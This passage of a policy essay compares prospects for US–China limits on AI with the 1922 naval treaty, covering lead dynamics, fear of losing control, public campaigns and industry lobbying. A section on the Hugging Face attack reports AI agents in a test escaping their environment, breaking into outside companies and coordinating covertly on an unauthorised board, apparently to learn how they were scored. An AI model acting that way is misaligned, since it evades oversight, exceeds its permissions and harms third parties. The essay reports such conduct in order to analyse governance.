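The United States and China also lead in different things. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson (not the historian quoted earlier) expects military power to depend on drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, training data from real wars, and the ability to organise all of these. He judges China the most obvious beneficiary because it dominates drone manufacturing and its AI industry is approaching parity, though it has little battlefield data. An American official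 who looks at chips and a Chinese official who looks at drones could therefore both expect to win. In 1921, by contrast, the naval powers all measured strength in capital ships.

### No Chinese Katō

No senior Chinese official appears to have said in public what Katō said about Japan. Chinese leaders want to speed up AI development and rely less on foreign technology, according to Chan and Castillo. The Cipher Brief reports that American intelligence agencies concluded in March that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. If China's leaders think they can do that, a ratio fixed in 2026 would lock in a disadvantage they expect to overcome. They may have private doubts even if their public statements are firm, as Katō's were in early 1921.

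In 1921 the likely winner of the naval race proposed limits, whereas in AI Trump, whose country leads, rejects them and Xi, whose country is behind, asks for coordination. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his November meeting with Trump described no specific safety mechanism. A country that is behind has reason to favour limits on the leader, so Xi's position fits the logic of the naval bargain. But he has not proposed a ceiling, and shared standards could also give China more influence without slowing anyone down.

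American talk of keeping the lead makes Chinese leaders suspicious of proposals for restraint. Amodei's essay called for cooperation with China on the pace of development but also for continued controls on advanced chips, because he thought a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times. Harding also combined an offer with a threat, but his offer included a definite share of naval strength for Japan.

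A single limit on AI training would be a worse deal for the leading country than the 1922 treaty was. The naval ratio let the United States keep a large advantage over Japan, whereas a training limit would let China develop models up to the same level as American ones. If the limit were set at the present American frontier, a country six months behind might reach it in about six months. The two governments could instead fix unequal shares of total compute, which would preserve some of the American lead. Chinese leaders would then have to accept formal second place, which was the part of the naval treaty that Japanese officers resented most.

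### Could a short lead become permanent?

Navies gained a lead in battleships slowly. If a country finished four battleships a year, a six-month lead amounted to two ships. A rival could see them under construction and start its own. A lead could also be lost, because old ships wore out and new designs could make a whole fleet obsolete. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 outclassed every earlier battleship, including the many Britain already had, so Germany could compete from a more equal start.

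AI could work differently if recursive self-improvement begins, because each better system would speed up the next round of research. The country that started first might then pull far ahead in a few months. In a worked example, two developers are six months apart, and each one's AI begins to improve itself at the same capability level. The table gives the leader's advantage when the follower reaches that level.

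| Time for capability to double after that point | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A government that expects the outcome in the last row would want a great deal in return for giving up a six-month lead. But in every row the follower is only six months behind, and if it develops in the same way, it will have today's leading system in six months. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop its rival.

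Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, make a similar point in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They dispute the idea, common in Washington, that the United States must win an AI race at all costs. Because the race has no finish line, they argue, the only lasting way to win would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They also argue that leads in AI shrink because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on its models' outputs.

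Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI self-improvement would be fast enough to create a durable lead. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and each further step in AI has needed much more computation. Even an AI that designed better AI would need chips and electricity. They think China might have an advantage in electricity, and write that in 2024 it added more generating capacity than the entire American grid has. China actually added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of the American total, though still several times what the United States added that year.

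Arbel and Tokson's argument about leaks is weaker in the case that matters most, where a developer uses its best model only for its own research. Rivals would then have no public release to learn from and no outputs to copy, though spies might still steal the weights. Arbel and Tokson also cite chipmaking machines, where a lead has lasted for decades. If chips turn out to limit self-improvement, that would help the United States. Their argument that a lead does not last by itself is stronger.

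Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI could achieve. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a complicated plan, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and systems with no network connection, so the leading country still could not safely invade. Armed forces also take years to absorb new AI, as The Cipher Brief notes, so a lead of a few months in models may bring little military benefit.

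Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a government could attack a rival out of fear that the rival was close to a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Japan's leaders acted on a forecast of this sort in 1941.

These beliefs affect the two test agreements differently. A president who thought a six-month lead would decide the future would refuse almost any ceiling, while one who agreed with Arbel and Tokson would lose little by accepting one. A warning agreement lets the leading country carry on, but disclosing a large run might show its rival how close it was to self-improving AI. A government that expected to win permanently would value secrecy about this most.

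### Fear of losing control

People who favour a halt argue that the winner of an AI race could be harmed by the system it built, which gives it a motive for restraint that the naval powers never had. A battleship could blow up at anchor, as the *Mutsu* did in 1943, but it could not escape its crew and act against the country that built it. A system much more capable than people might do that if its developers had not learned to control it. Arbel and Tokson compare racing to build such a system to "collective suicide".

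Another invented example shows how this could change the leader's mind. A country gets 1 for winning the race and −1 for losing it, but both countries get −10 if the winner loses control of AI. If both stop, each gets 0. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the winner has a probability *p* of losing control. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)(0.8 − 0.2) − 10*p* to the leader, or 0.6 − 10.6*p*. If the leader stops and its rival carries on with the same risk, the leader gets −1 − 9*p* on average.

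| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Leader races | Leader stops alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | −1.45 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.46 | −1.90 | 0 |

The likely winner would rather both countries stopped if the risk of losing control is above about 6 per cent. The likely loser prefers that at any level of risk. But the likely winner would still rather race than stop alone, so even a badly frightened government might continue until it had an agreement. Stopping alone would look better if it gave the rival time to be more careful. The threshold depends on how bad losing control would be. If that outcome were valued at only −2, the likely winner would accept a risk of up to 23 per cent.

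Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, swarms of AI agents could be powerful enough to take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Trump dismissed such fears as "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. In November he told other leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Pete Hegseth, his defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By alignment he meant getting AI to act as people intend.

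Chinese officials also express more than one kind of fear. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and losing that control is a danger both countries could share. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September about hostile forces using AI against China and named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as tools that could make hacking easier. A government that fears its rival's AI has a reason to catch up, and it has a reason to stop only if it also fears its own AI.

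Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions addresses a small part of the shared danger, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". Neither leader had to give up any prospect of winning. Both would have to under a ceiling, and Trump would have to believe that the risk was high enough to justify limiting a race he expects to win.

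## War weariness and organised public pressure

A president who expects to win a race and does not fear what winning would bring may still seek limits because he fears his voters. In 1921 many Americans and Britons were tired of war and its costs, and campaigners used this feeling to press their governments to meet and cut their navies. Public feeling can make a policy popular once somebody has proposed it, but an organised campaign puts a particular policy in front of politicians and makes it politically risky to refuse. Most Americans in 2026 think AI is developing too fast, but the campaigns that draw on this feeling ask for different things, and only some of them want an agreement with China.

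### The belief that arms races cause wars

The First World War killed about nine million soldiers. Somogyi and Blanton write that voters in the victorious democracies, who now included women, feared new arms races and thought the earlier ones on land and sea had helped to cause the war. Britain and Germany had competed to build battleships for years before the war. Historians still argue about how much that race contributed to it, since Germany had largely given up the race by 1912 to spend more on its army.

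The belief that naval races could lead to war influenced decisions whether or not it was right, because it made battleships look dangerous as well as expensive. According to The National Interest, Lloyd George feared in December 1920 that a battleship race with the United States might lead to war, as the race with Germany had. He told colleagues that a decision to compete would be the biggest since 1914, and conceivably bigger.

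### Borah's resolution

In December 1920 Senator William Borah, a Republican from Idaho, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan agree to cut their naval building for five years. He had fought to keep the United States out of the League of Nations, and he wanted to disprove President Wilson's warning that a country outside the League would need a huge navy. The Harvard Crimson (1920) welcomed the proposal because it answered Japan's objection that Japan could not limit its navy while the Americans were free to build. Meanwhile, Wilson's navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, was asking a House committee for $600 million and warning it against any "naval holiday".

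That resolution won too little support, as EBSCO recounts, so Borah introduced another in April 1921, after Harding took office. It asked the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference to "substantially" reduce naval spending and building. Borah then tried to attach it to the annual naval spending bill. Several of the dates below come from newspaper reports summarised in three 2021 posts on the history blog JFK+50: *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House*, *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* and *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal*. The vote of 6 July is from Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*.

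| Date in 1921 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May | The Senate's naval committee rejects Borah's proposal, following Harding's wishes |
| 24 May | The Senate votes 45 to 23 for a navy of 120,000 men, 20,000 more than the House wanted |
| 25 May | The Senate adopts Borah's amendment by 74 votes to none |
| 27 May | House leaders, after talking to Harding, promise "unyielding opposition" |
| 29 June | The House accepts the amendment, with only four votes against |
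| 6 July | The Senate approves the final spending bill by 43 votes to 7 |
| 8 July | Hughes asks the other powers whether they would attend a conference |

On consecutive days, the Senate voted for a larger navy and for talks on naval limitation. Most senators evidently wanted to cut the navy, but only if the other powers cut theirs too.

On 30 May 1921, Joseph Kenworthy, a member of Parliament, asked Lloyd George to respond to the Senate's unanimous decision and to stop spending on new warships in the meantime (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 May 1921 vol 142 cc585-6*, 1921). Lloyd George replied that he had followed the proceedings but had not yet received an invitation.

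### Women's groups, churches and unions

American women's groups and churches were campaigning before Congress acted. The Women's Committee for World Disarmament held meetings around the country in May 1921, and the Federal Council of Churches asked ministers to preach on disarmament on 5 June.

On 8 September, after Harding had sent his invitations, seventeen organisations met in Washington and set up a national council to coordinate the campaign. The organisations included farmers' associations, women's groups, teachers, Quakers, and Protestant, Catholic and Jewish bodies. The Women's Trade Union League was the only labour organisation there, although Samuel Gompers, leader of the American Federation of Labor, sat on the committee Harding appointed to advise the American delegates. The council sent speakers to public meetings and distributed books such as Will Irwin's *The Next War*, which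 argued that another war would end civilisation because of aircraft, submarines and gas.

By mid-December Harding's advisory committee had counted letters and resolutions sent on behalf of about 12 million people, most of them in favour of naval cuts. The total probably includes every member of a church or club that sent a single resolution, so it exaggerates how many people took part. It was still large for a country of about 108 million.

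Borah argued that the powers should disarm before settling their political disputes. In a September 1921 essay that Teaching American History reprints, he wrote that diplomats had tried settling disputes first for three hundred years and armaments had only grown. He thought that if the powers stopped their arms race, they could settle their quarrels in the Pacific under "the compelling power of public opinion".

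The council started too late to have prompted Harding's invitation, but it may have helped the treaty through the Senate. The Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles twice, but in March 1922 it approved the naval treaty by 74 votes to 1.

### Press barons in London, one politician in Tokyo

In Britain the loudest pressure came from newspaper owners, and they were more concerned about money than peace. Lord Northcliffe and his brother Lord Rothermere owned conservative papers of the kind that usually supported the navy. Northcliffe asked why nations should waste fortunes on "probably useless battleships" when medical research needed the money. Rothermere campaigned against what he called the government's "squandermania". According to The National Interest, Lloyd George offered Rothermere the post of First Lord of the Admiralty. When he declined, it went to Lord Lee, with instructions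 to cut spending whatever the admirals thought.

Japan also had a disarmament campaign, but it was much weaker. Ozaki Yukio, a veteran member of the Diet, proposed naval limits there in February 1921 and lost by 285 votes to 38. He then toured the country giving speeches and handing out postcards for people to return with their opinions. More than nine in ten of the roughly 31,000 who replied agreed with him, but people who attend a disarmament speech are not typical of the public. Only about one in twenty Japanese people could vote, so politicians had less to fear from public opinion than their American counterparts. Japan's leaders accepted limits mainly because they could not afford a race and did not expect to win it.

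### Did the movement force Harding's hand?

Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed Harding's policy. The National Interest says that Congress "forced Harding's hand". Somogyi and Blanton say that Harding saw a chance to gain political capital from a popular cause.

There is a good case that Harding was compelled at least to issue the invitation. In December 1920 he had called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine", and his allies opposed Borah's amendment until the votes went against them. But the amendment only requested a conference, and Harding had already told Congress the following April about a meeting of nations to prevent aggression, according to ProQuest's *67th Congress*. British ministers were also preparing to propose a conference on the Pacific, which gave Hughes a reason to move first. Congress probably made the conference happen sooner and focus on navies.

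Harding then used the public movement that had pushed him into talks to put pressure on Britain and Japan. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge dined with him before the conference and found that he felt strongly about finishing the American battlecruisers. Harding also wanted an opening offer that would "satisfy the desires of the country" and put the blame on the other powers if they refused. Raza (2022), in a history thesis at Columbia University, argues that Harding's administration used the press as a tool of foreign policy. The conference adjourned for two days after Hughes's speech, and according to American Heritage, world opinion was overwhelmingly behind the American plan by the time it resumed.

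Borah's amendment gave no figures, so a much milder treaty than the one Hughes proposed would have satisfied it.

### How long the window stayed open

War weariness lasted for more than a decade, longer than governments' willingness to make agreements. It did not prevent the failure of the Geneva conference of 1927. Women's organisations brought petitions with over eight million signatures to the Disarmament Conference of 1932. In 1934 and 1935 more than 11 million Britons voted in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national poll, and about nine in ten favoured reducing armaments by international agreement. By the time organisers announced the result, Germany was openly rearming and Japan had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

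Public pressure also failed to produce limits on armies, partly because of the problems with inspection and partly because many French people had concluded from the war that a strong army was the best way to prevent another German invasion. Germany had invaded France twice since 1870.

### What Americans and Chinese think of AI

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled Americans about AI from 24 to 28 September 2026. In Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, the pollsters report that eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives more of the results:

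| View | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The pace is about right | 27% |
| AI is developing too slowly | 8% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | 67% |

Concern crosses party lines, as it did in 1921. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast". Slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important, so Trump's main argument against slowing down does not persuade most of them.

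This concern has not yet become organised pressure. Respondents could call human control, economic growth and protection for workers all very important without saying which they would give up for the others. When asked which party they trusted on AI, 39 per cent said neither, and the two parties were almost level. A politician therefore cannot be sure of winning votes by taking up the issue. Street protest has also been small. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) showed a small group holding signs outside City Hall when New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety in October.

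No comparable Chinese poll about the pace of AI appears to be public. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The online sample in China was more urban and educated than the population, and people can like AI products while fearing more powerful systems. But even worried Chinese citizens could not organise as Americans did in 1921, because the Communist Party does not allow independent national campaigns.

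### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigns against data centres are the nearest thing to a mass movement. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks them, counted 142 groups in 24 American states by early 2025 and estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in about two years. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm races.

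Most of these groups object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills. They win if the company builds somewhere else, which does nothing to slow AI development. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an August 2026 post on the blog Continuations, proposes connecting their cause with arms control through an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would limit how many gigawatts of data centres it adds, declare its largest sites, account for its chips and admit inspectors. The post argues that such a limit would be popular because opposition to data centres is one of the few things that left and right share.

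The proposal gives an unfocused complaint a specific aim, as Borah did. But someone opposing a nearby data centre has little reason to care what China builds, and under a cap on new sites, existing chips could still be used to train more capable models. Trump did not make a deal during Xi's visit to Washington in September, despite the hope expressed in the post.

### The employees' letter

AI company employees have made the most specific request. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them published an open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number of signatories later passed 1,200. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that AI companies may be close to automating their own research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure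 not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both told CNN that they supported the aim (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

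The open letter from frontier lab employees does not ask for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that this widened its support, because people could sign without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down or how serious the dangers were. The drawback is that a government could satisfy the letter by funding research. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Even so, a warning agreement would need tools for monitoring large training runs, and a ceiling could not work without them.

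These signatories have influence that the churches and women's groups of 1921 lacked, because they understand the technology and their employers would struggle to replace many of them. They have fewer votes, though. Some hold shares that a slowdown might make less valuable, which makes their support more credible, but that support may not last if a real limit threatens their companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

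The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. During OpenAI's hacking test, models including GPT-5.6 Sol used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their closed environment. Over several days they attacked Hugging Face and targeted another firm, Modal Labs, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

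METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the break-in that Hugging Face announced on 16 July. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI worked out four days after the announcement that its own agents were probably responsible.

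The attack was a real warning, because nobody had ordered the agents to attack a real company and their developer did not notice in time. OpenAI paused some of its training, but the attack did not produce a shared demand. The Indian Express reports that the industry divided afterwards, with some prominent figures campaigning for open-weight models and others against them.

The attack's effect on public opinion is hard to measure, because the AP-NORC poll came two months later and did not repeat any question asked before the attack. In 2023, before the attack, the Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent two years earlier.

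The voluntary White House accord and the plan for an incident channel with China both came in September, after the July attack. Other AI agents had also breached outside systems by then, so it is hard to say how much the attack contributed. Members of both parties proposed laws, but Pointer reported in October that none was likely to advance soon.

A request for talks would be easier to pass than a ban. Borah attached his request to a spending bill that Harding needed, and the Democrats who won Congress in November could attach a similar one to a bill that Trump needs. Trump could ignore it, as Harding could have ignored Borah's.

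### Does it take a catastrophe?

The naval limits of 1922 followed the First World War, but governments have also accepted arms limits without such a catastrophe. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened American and Soviet leaders without leading to war, and within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. No disaster preceded the missile treaty of 1987, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. War on the Rocks points out that states have signed arms agreements when relations were good as well as when they were bad.

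A catastrophe does not always lead to an agreement. The Second World War killed several times as many people as the First, but in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control nuclear weapons, and an arms race followed. Even after 1918, the American government kept building battleships for about three years.

For a disaster to create public pressure for limits, voters also have to blame it on the race itself. Many people after 1918 believed that competition in arms had caused the war, so limiting arms was an obvious remedy. The Hugging Face attack looks more like the result of one company's poor security, and the first remedy for that is domestic rules rather than a treaty. Even a larger AI disaster might make rival governments race harder if each blamed the other's systems. People who fear losing control of AI also worry that the worst accident would leave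 nobody able to negotiate.

### Vaynman on political upheaval

Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote the studies of monitoring and dual-use technology discussed earlier, gives a different explanation for when these windows open in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). She argues that rivals are more likely to sign arms agreements when domestic political volatility makes them unsure about each other. She uses the term for changes in a country's politics that could alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a new cabinet or public unrest.

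An example with invented values shows how uncertainty can help. Suppose an agreement with strict monitoring is worth 4 to a government if its rival intends to comply and −2 if the rival intends to cheat. An agreement without monitoring is worth 5 and −8 respectively in the same two cases, and having no agreement is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival intends to cheat | Value with strict monitoring | Value without monitoring | Best choice |
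|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.4 | −6.7 | No agreement |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | Strict monitoring |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | No monitoring |

A government that is almost sure its rival would cheat refuses any deal. If political upheaval in the rival state lowers its estimate of the chance of cheating from 0.9 to 0.5, the government still does not trust the rival, but an agreement with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. Vaynman calls this path "risking". In what she calls "hedging", two governments that had relied on informal restraint become less sure of each other and write that restraint into an agreement with light monitoring.

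Vaynman's main case is the 1987 missile treaty. American officials could not tell whether Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, really meant to change policy. In late 1986 his advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in that year's midterm elections. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), the dissertation behind the book, Vaynman also tested the theory on agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other influences.

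The effect is an average, and most upheavals do not lead to a treaty. Unrest may also coincide with the end of a war or a shortage of money, either of which could itself encourage agreement. The book has no case study of the interwar naval treaties, but they fit the hedging path fairly well. Britain and the United States had recently been allies, a new American president had just taken office, and the powers signed a treaty that provided for declarations but no inspectors.

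Between the United States and China, risking is the more relevant path, because each expects the other to cheat. The Democratic victory in November gives Chinese leaders some reason to wonder whether American policy will change. Americans have no similar reason to reconsider, since Xi has led China since 2012 and there has been no visible upheaval there. In 1987 both governments had grounds for doubt.

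### Would pressure in one country be enough?

The naval treaty did not require equal public pressure in every country. The campaign was strongest in the United States, and Japan signed without much of one because it had other motives. American voters could similarly push their government towards an AI agreement while Chinese leaders negotiated for their own reasons, such as access to chips or fear of losing control. Without such a motive, China would not sign, even if public pressure led the United States to propose a treaty.

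Public pressure in one country can also weaken that country's bargaining position. Japan kept to its 60 per cent ratio only while its leaders believed the Americans would otherwise build more warships. If Chinese leaders expect American voters to slow American AI development anyway, they can wait and offer nothing in return.

That risk depends on what campaigners ask for. Borah wanted all three navies to cut together, so his success gave Japan no reason to think the Americans would stop alone. Kenworthy wanted Britain to stop building before talks began. Lloyd George instead ordered four battlecruisers in October, and so had something to give up in Washington. The employees' letter resembles Borah's request because it calls for an international effort. The campaigns against data centres are closer to Kenworthy's demand, and every site they block leaves the United States with less to trade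 for Chinese restraint.

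## Industry lobbying against limits

Companies that profit from an arms race can campaign against limits, just as churches and women's groups campaigned for them in 1921. American shipbuilders secretly paid a lobbyist to oppose limits at the 1927 Geneva naval conference. AI companies and their investors have much more to lose from limits than the shipbuilders did. Political groups they finance spent over $100 million on the 2026 American elections, but more than half of that money supported candidates who favoured stricter regulation.

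### A lobbyist at Geneva

Three American companies, Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding, had $53,744,000 of new navy work at stake when the Geneva conference opened, according to the Senate Munitions Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936). That is about $1 billion in today's prices. They needed the work because orders had fallen sharply in 1926, as Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) recounts. Time's *Epic Lobby* reported that Clinton Bardo, the president of New York Shipbuilding, later said there had been serious doubt whether his company could keep building ships.

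On 17 March 1927, executives of these companies hired William Shearer, who had lobbied for shipbuilders before and recently published a novel about a Japanese plot to crush the United States. He spent six weeks in Geneva with press credentials from the New York *Daily News*. In a letter to a church peace group, he denied representing any company.

Shearer gave reporters daily statements attacking the British, along with tables of gun sizes and tonnages from a US Navy booklet. He told them that Britain already had more battleship tonnage than the Washington treaty allowed. The *New York Times* repeated the claim, and Britain protested to the State Department. It was misleading because the treaty let Britain keep the excess for the time being. William Bridgeman, who led the British delegation, later accused Shearer of "monstrous misstatements", according to the newspaper item *Naval Propaganda*.

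Eugene Grace, Bethlehem's president, said he learned of the arrangement only in December 1927 and then ordered it ended. But the Senate Munitions Committee found that shipbuilders were paying Shearer while he promoted a war scare with Britain in 1928 and 1929. When the House passed a bill for fifteen new cruisers, he was at the Capitol handing out anti-British pamphlets based on his Geneva material, according to Time's *Lobbyist Shearer*.

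### The lawsuit and the Senate hearings

The arrangement became a scandal because Shearer, who thought the companies owed him more money, sued Bethlehem, Newport News and the owner of New York Shipbuilding in the summer of 1929. The sums below come from Time's *Arson*, a report of Bardo's testimony in Papers Past, and Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929). The White House followed Hoover's statement with a letter from Grace.

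| Amount | What it was for | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | Promoting the American merchant fleet, from December 1926 | Grace |
| $25,000 | Attending the Geneva conference | Grace |
| About $46,750 | All payments by the three companies | Bardo |
| Over $50,000 | Payments that Shearer acknowledged | Hoover, citing the lawsuit |
| $257,655 | Further pay that Shearer demanded | Time |

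President Hoover was by then negotiating with Britain over a new naval treaty. In his statement of 6 September, he accepted that any American could campaign openly for a larger navy. But he thought it plainly wrong for companies with a financial interest in warships to try secretly to influence the public or officials. He asked the Attorney General what the government could do.

The Senate also ordered an inquiry at Borah's request. The hearings ran from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930 and were published as the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930). The companies said that they had sent Shearer only to observe and that he had campaigned on his own initiative. Borah asked whether they were living in "an intellectual cave". The Australian Press Association's *Big Navy Propaganda* reported that Charles Schwab, Bethlehem's chairman, called hiring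 Shearer "most unwise". Frederick Palen, a vice president of Newport News, took responsibility for employing Shearer and resigned.

The Munitions Committee reexamined the affair in 1935 and noted discrepancies between what the shipbuilders told the two inquiries. It found that they had admitted an interest in the conference failing, and that Shearer had reported their "delight" when it did.

### Did Shearer wreck the conference?

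It is certain that the companies paid Shearer and that he agitated against the British proposals, but much less likely that he caused the conference to fail.

His claims varied with his audience. While suing for more money, he said he had spent sums "well up in six figures" to break up the conference. He also claimed that eight large cruisers were under construction because of him. But he told the senators that he did not claim to have broken up the conference, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*.

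Wythe Williams, who covered the talks for the *New York Times*, thought people at Geneva would say Shearer had earned his money if the companies had hired him to help wreck the talks. Fanning, who used British, American and Japanese records, concludes that Shearer "made little real difference". Shearer learned little of importance and missed the biggest leak of the conference. French journalists were the first to reveal that information, the size of the British cruiser demand.

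Fanning's evidence also shows that leaders in both countries were willing to let the talks fail over cruisers. President Coolidge wanted a firm statement of the American position and cabled, "Let blame fall where may." Frank Schofield, an American naval adviser, told a colleague that the United States could "quite well afford" to break up the conference. Churchill and most of the British cabinet were also willing to see it fail. None of them depended on Shearer's handouts for these views. The dispute also outlasted his exposure, and The Spectator (1929) found it essentially unchanged two years after the conference.

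The companies could still have had good reason to hire him. Suppose a treaty would have cancelled all $53.7 million of their work, and that they expected a profit of 25 per cent over cost, slightly less than the lowest rate the Munitions Committee reported for their 1927 cruisers. The treaty would have cost them about $10.7 million in profit. A $25,000 fee would have been worth paying even if it raised the chance that the treaty would fail by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Lobbying can make financial sense for companies with this much at stake even when it will probably change nothing.

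### From the scandal to the Nye Committee

The scandal helped Hoover before the London conference of 1930, and The Spectator thought he knew that it did. Shipbuilders who had just disowned one secret lobbyist could not easily send another, and the Senate hearings ended only ten days before the conference opened. But the exposure was probably a minor cause of the London treaty, which depended on Britain's lower cruiser demand and both governments' preparations.

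It also gave critics of the arms trade a documented case. In 1934 the Senate set up the Munitions Committee under Gerald Nye, partly because many Americans suspected that bankers and arms makers had drawn their country into the First World War. The Nye Committee reported in 1935 that some shipbuilders might circulate war scares "in the interests of their own pocket-books", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Alleged Graft* (1935). The committee found profits of up to 36.9 per cent on cruisers, and all its members agreed that the munitions industry needed at least strict regulation.

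The committee also found signs that the navy used the shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests. Shearer testified that he had received secret navy information and that Admiral William Pratt had urged him to go to Geneva. The navy was the only American buyer of cruisers, but its officers wanted more of them, so they had little reason to stop their suppliers from campaigning.

### Why shipbuilders did not stop the 1922 treaty

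American shipbuilders do not seem to have fought the Washington treaty in this way, although it cancelled far more work than was at stake in Geneva. One reason is that both the president and Congress wanted limits in 1921, so a shipyard that opposed them risked offending the people who paid for its ships. The Taranaki Daily News' *Navy Propaganda Inquiry* (1929) reports Shearer's testimony that the government later used its power over Bethlehem. He said Bardo had told him that Frank Kellogg, Coolidge's Secretary of State, made the company drop Shearer by threatening to pursue an old $15 million lawsuit. The story is hearsay from a man with a grievance, but Bethlehem was vulnerable to such a threat.

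The shipbuilders also had less to fear in 1921. The government paid them for work already done on the cancelled ships, so they lost only future profits. After the war, the navy had also let builders start another $181 million of destroyers, which the Munitions Committee called probably the largest post-war favour any government had done for arms makers. By 1927 those orders had run out.

Opposing disarmament in public would have been unpopular. In November 1921 Schwab reportedly said he would gladly see Bethlehem's war-making machinery at the bottom of the ocean if the Washington conference brought lasting peace. But in 1927 his company was secretly helping to pay Shearer.

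Shipbuilders also had little time to organise in 1921. Hughes gave no warning before he named the ships he wanted to scrap, and the powers signed the treaty within three months. In February 1927 Coolidge announced his plan for a conference, so the companies had time to hire Shearer three months before it opened. The evidence does not show which of these differences mattered most, but a company's willingness to fight a limit depends on more than the value of its contracts.

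### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies lobby Congress directly. According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much larger sums went into the midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Of the two main networks, Leading the Future favours light federal regulation, and Public First favours stricter oversight. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First gets much of its money from Anthropic. The fundraising figures below are from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the rest is from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After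 $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million, half from Anthropic |
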